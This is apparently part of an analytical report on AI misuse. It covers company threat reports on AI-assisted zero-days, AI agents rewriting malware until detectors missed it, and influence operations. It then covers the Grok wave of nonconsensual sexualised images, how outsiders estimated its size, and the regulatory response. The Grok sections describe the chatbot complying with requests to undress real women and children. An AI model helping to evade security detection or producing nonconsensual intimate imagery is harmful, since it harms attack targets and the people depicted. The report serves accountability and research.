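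The best evidence of a new ability is in Google's May report. Criminals had planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Google believes this was the first time it had found a zero-day exploit developed with AI. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating, both typical of a language model. That is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google adds that the flaw was a logic error, a kind that conventional scanners tend to miss and language models can be good at noticing.

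Anthropic reports similar cases. Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, used Claude to search for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs many websites, and took over at least four sites. Anthropic also states that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. That is consistent with these cases if "technique" means a kind of attack, since people were finding and exploiting unknown flaws long before AI.

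Specifying for whom an ability is new resolves much of the disagreement. One person working in line with the Chinese government's aims knew no Arabic but used Claude to hold recruitment conversations in Syrian dialect. Intelligence services have always been able to do this with a translator, but this person could not have done it alone. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google reached a conclusion close to Anthropic's, that AI lets small groups attempt work that once required a state's resources.

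Neither company has measured this effect against what the same people could have done with ordinary software or another model. In one theft, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, or roughly one a minute. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. A conventional script could also copy tokens that fast, once someone had written it. Understanding an unfamiliar system well enough to write the script is harder, and Anthropic does not estimate how long that would have taken without Claude.

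More output did not necessarily mean more effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of the articles attracted little visible interest. Across the nine influence operations Anthropic rated, most of the content drew few real readers, and the widest audiences came through state media that already had them. Google also found that AI had brought no breakthrough for such campaigns. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said AI was lowering the cost of surveillance but not changing whom governments target, The Next Web reported.

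### One operation seen from two sides

Outsiders can check some of these accounts. In the September report, Anthropic describes Russian-speaking hackers who targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. When security software flagged their malware, AI agents rewrote and retested it until the software no longer detected it. The hackers also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to their own servers, which offered malware disguised as a fix or update.

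On 31 July, about six weeks before Anthropic's report, Microsoft (2026) described the hotel attacks. Several details match, including fake updates and malware that stops a computer from updating its defences. Anthropic lists a program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service". Microsoft also saw the hackers changing their malware rapidly. Comments in one program explained how it avoided particular Microsoft detection rules, and their style suggested that an AI model had helped write the program. This fits Anthropic's account of agents that rewrote malware after each detection.

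Microsoft concluded that AI had supported "a significant portion" of the operation, but that one of the main phishing methods was not fundamentally new. Its report is good evidence that the attacks happened and that the hackers used AI. Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the investigation, so the report is not fully independent, and only Anthropic has the records of what Claude did.

The security firm ReliaQuest disclosed the hotel attacks first, on 23 July, as The Record and Microsoft both acknowledge. ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) reported four days later that the attacks had reached several US cities and parts of India and Saudi Arabia. These early accounts support the basic facts but leave doubt about who was responsible. According to CPO Magazine, ReliaQuest linked a similar campaign to a different Russian group, which belongs to military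 intelligence. Microsoft believes the two groups use similar methods but work separately.

Some of Anthropic's other cases also have outside support. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya. Anthropic also found a public post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that matched text from Claude word for word. It published indicators of compromise for many of its cases, which it had not done in its report on the 2025 espionage campaign.

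Less public evidence supports the claims about the dating apps, the Malian system and most of the copying. Apple, Google or the other AI companies that Anthropic notified could confirm parts of these cases, but outsiders still depend mainly on Anthropic's word.

### What the reports leave uncounted

Anthropic warns that the cases in its reports "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Such cases are useful to defenders, who need to know what is possible. But they will make misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is, and differences between one year's report and the next may mostly reflect what investigators considered new. The title of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst. That may be a sensible assumption for defenders, but it doesn't measure how many threat actors use AI.

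None of the companies gives the total number of misuse cases or the share that it catches. In principle, independent reports could help to estimate the total. Biologists use a similar method to count animals, by catching a sample twice and seeing how many appear both times. If Anthropic finds a operations, outside investigators find b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = ab / m

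Suppose Anthropic finds 40 misuse operations and outsiders find 30, with 6 in common. Anthropic has then found a fifth of the operations that outsiders found. If it has found a fifth of all operations, there are about 200. This estimate is reliable only if the two searches are independent and every operation is equally easy to find. The searches aren't independent if investigators share tips. If tips raise the overlap from 6 to 15, the estimate falls to 80. The estimate is also too low because skilled attackers are harder for everyone to find. Companies publish only some of their cases, so outsiders don't have the numbers for this calculation.

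Some misuse leaves the developer no record to study. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, as the builders of Mali's surveillance system did for at least part of their work. Anthropic found a reseller that sent requests through a service designed to keep no record of their content. Google does not think the criminals behind the AI-written zero-day used its model, Gemini. It detected the zero-day because it investigates break-ins as well as misuse of Gemini, and a company that could study only its own model's traffic would have missed the case.

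Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models except for one copying case. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but attackers also had fewer chances to misuse these models because Mythos was not open to the general public and Fable launched only in 2026. Anthropic could also have missed some misuse.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. They sell AI, and several also sell security services, so they can benefit from reports that make AI look powerful and their own staff look vigilant. Anthropic's admission of safeguard failures makes its reporting more credible, since a report written only for publicity would probably have left them out, but readers still can't tell how many failures it omitted.

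### Changes to classifiers and tests

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic extended its classifiers and other detectors to cover techniques common among the highest-risk accounts. The company was also developing ways to recognise attacks that run for many steps without human input. On its most capable models, it began blocking some requests in real time, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft. Defenders who need help with riskier work can apply for access through a verification programme.

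The September cases led to further changes. Anthropic said it was using the failures in the Chinese surveillance cases to develop new safeguards and train its models. It launched new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives, and its researchers created tests of how well models can develop conventional weapons or locate people from scraps of information. Anthropic says it developed the tests in tandem with the report, so the cases may have prompted them or may just have been under investigation at the same time. Google also fed observations from its September cases into its models' safety systems, according to SecurityBrief.

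None of these accounts gives detection rates before and after a change, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new classifiers help. The copying cases offer a little evidence. Researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's skill at cyberattacks and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

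## Sexualised images made with Grok, counted by outsiders

The wave of sexualised images made with Grok in December 2025 and January 2026 happened in public, unlike most of the misuse in Anthropic's threat reports. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. People on X can mention Grok in a post, and it replies publicly. In late December 2025, users became able to edit photos on the site with a short instruction. Many told Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis without their consent, and Grok posted the results.

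*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that a single request to Grok on X was enough to make and spread a sexualised image of someone. Previously, a person had to find a suitable tool, upload a photo of the victim, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere.

### From the first warnings to the restrictions

Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, estimated that about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute appeared in the part of Grok's output it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. That day Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*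 (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The article used data from a company that collects posts on X.

French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January. On 5 January AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of 20,000 images.

X limited Grok's image replies to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), which sharply reduced the number of images. Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images. In mid-January X announced that its Grok account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) described the new limit more narrowly, as applying only where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly did not respond to requests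 for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

### Three million images from a sample of 20,000

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. With help from AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these counts and the estimated total of 4.6 million images.

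If x of n sampled images have some feature, and Grok posted N images in all, the estimated number with that feature is N × x / n. The published results imply that N was about 4.62 million, so

sexualised images: 4.62 million × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million
sexualised images of children: 4.62 million × 101 / 20,000 ≈ 23,300

Each sampled image therefore stands for about 231 images on X. Over 11 days, three million images is about 190 a minute.

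The larger estimate has little sampling error. The standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.34 percentage points here, which gives a 95% range of 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors could matter more. If the AI wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other images as a sexualised child and nobody corrected it, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. Missed cases would make the estimate too low, and people also find it hard to judge age from a picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse appeared on X, but 23,000 is the middle of a range, not the minimum. The Center also counted swimwear as sexualised, so some of the images may not meet a legal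 definition of abuse material.

The three million figure uses the same broad definition, which covers images showing sexual positions, revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or fluids meant to look sexual, whether or not the person agreed. It would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example. The figure is good evidence of how much sexualised material Grok produced, but it does not measure how much of it was nonconsensual.

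For the *Times*, Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics had found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images it sampled, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives 43%, close to the *Times* figure, although the AI Forensics sample came from 25 December to 1 January. TechSpot reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%. The share depends on the definition and the days chosen, but even the *Times* estimate amounts to 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

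### What remained after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues studied Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They set up ten accounts to load the page of replies at random times and collected about two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these conversations, and the team could analyse 50,041 of them.

An open model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. One of the researchers reviewed every flag and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users wrote as though the picture showed themselves. Excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

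Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled, while the Center counted any image that looked sexualised, so the difference between 65% and 3% does not measure how well the restrictions worked. The 3% rate may also be somewhat low. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images in 1,436 conversations, and X or the users may have deleted some of them because they were abusive. If all the missing images were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.

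Reviewing the flags also could not recover cases that Qwen3.5 had missed. The published accuracy figures imply about one miss among 100 unflagged conversations that the team checked. If 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were real cases, that would add about 470 cases and raise the rate to 4.0%. One miss is too few to correct the rate reliably, but a model that seems to miss almost nothing in a balanced test can still miss many cases in ordinary traffic.

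The requests came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for 20% of the confirmed cases. Banning those nine early could have prevented these cases, unless they came back with new accounts. Blocking individual requests is harder because three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change, such as a shorter hem and a new pose, and many of these edits look harmless alone. The researchers conclude that safeguards need to consider the original photo and the whole exchange.

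### A missed harm or a permissive design

It is still unclear what xAI tested before the editing feature came out. British regulators are examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The European Commission is asking whether X assessed Grok's risks and sent the Commission a report before deployment, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

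A very small test would have been enough to reveal the problem. If Grok complied with half of all requests to put a stranger in a bikini (a rate chosen for illustration), a tester who made ten requests would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing it refuse all ten (0.5¹⁰).

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) describes an early January post from Grok that blamed "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The post is poor evidence of what Grok's developer knew, because the chatbot generated it. In its own statement, X put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated as if they had uploaded it.

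But the company had earlier warnings. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would remove women's clothes in public replies on X. In August xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content. Vergnolle concludes that the lack of safeguards was not accidental. She cites internal documents, reported by the *Washington Post*, which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok, and that one report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

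The order of the restrictions supports her. X first limited who could undress people and left the ability itself in place. The best defence of that step is that a payment record makes an abuser easier to trace, but this does little for the person in the picture. An oversight is a weak explanation for an ability that the press had described seven months earlier. Of the ways testing can miss a harm, this case looks most like a company's failure to act on a warning. The speed of the growth was harder to foresee, since it came partly from users copying requests they saw in public.

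### Private images and pooled complaints

To estimate a total, researchers need a random sample of images and the number of images it was drawn from. Public replies on X provided both, and X's data distinguished images Grok made from images users uploaded. For Grok's app and website, and for ChatGPT, only the company that runs the service has either one. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation found people had used the Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, but the foundation had no comparable way to count them. Outsiders learned about the harm in long ChatGPT conversations largely from families and lawsuits, which didn't provide a total either.

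Researchers can count even public posts only while they are able to collect them. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into sexualised images by the group AlgorithmWatch. Musk also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over data it collected from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the Center published its Grok estimate.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes a public channel that would not depend on access to conversations. Anyone affected by an AI system could describe what happened. An administrator, such as the developer, a business customer or an outside body, would pool the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged. The proposal is based on the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines, which is used to find effects that people report more often than expected.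 If a channel normally received four reports of a problem a week, chance alone would produce twelve or more in only about one week in 1,000, so twelve in a week would justify an investigation.

Such a channel would suit the Grok case better than the feedback buttons inside a chatbot, because the women in the photos were often not using Grok themselves, and a user who got the image he wanted had no reason to complain. It would also collect reports of problems that are too dull or too private to spread on social media, where complaints about ChatGPT's flattery spread partly because they were funny.

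Pooled reports, like the existing incident databases, could not show how common a harm is, because a woman can't report an image that someone made in a private app and never showed her. Reports also help only if someone acts on them. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which X removed none of the content reported as nonconsensual sexual material within three weeks, but quickly removed content reported for copyright infringement. There were many public complaints about Grok by the first days of January.

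### Where the regulators stood in late 2026

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation on 12 January 2026 and could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X had fixed a separate fault in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) listed the case as open, with no provisional finding against X. That month The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented.

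The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 3 December, Vergnolle described the case as unresolved. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law.

On 2 December a new ban took effect under the EU's AI Act. It covers AI systems intended to make nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The second category matters more for a general tool like Grok, because it makes adequate safeguards a condition of release. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*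 (2026).

Enforcement will be hard. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest sites that use AI to undress people were still available in at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. In Britain, Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom has warned that current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. This also makes it harder for Ofcom to act on the private images that outsiders cannot count.

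### Whether a developer would have to report such a harm

Three laws require some AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. They differ greatly in what counts as one.

| Law | Incidents a developer must report | Deadline | Grok images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of it; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that raises that risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
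| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same list, after amendments that followed California's law | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" for the most powerful general-purpose models; usually 15 days for high-risk systems, and less for deaths and infrastructure | Arguably |

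Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Neither three million sexualised images nor a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would fit this definition. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude would fit only if it had caused far more damage than anyone has reported.

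The EU definition is much broader. Editing a stranger's photo into a sexual image may breach data protection duties, which protect a fundamental right, and the distress it causes could amount to serious harm to health. It is unclear whether the reporting duty applied to Grok. An image-editing chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, so the duty would have to come from the rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which might not cover the model that made the images.

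If they did, xAI had a duty to report from the start, although the authorities began enforcing the Act only on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The EU's voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter xAI signed, allows 15 days to report incidents involving fundamental rights. Counting from 31 December, a report would have been due by 15 January. By then, the images had been in the news for two weeks and Ofcom had opened its case. Such a report would be more useful for images made in Grok's private app, where the authorities may have no other way to learn how many there are.
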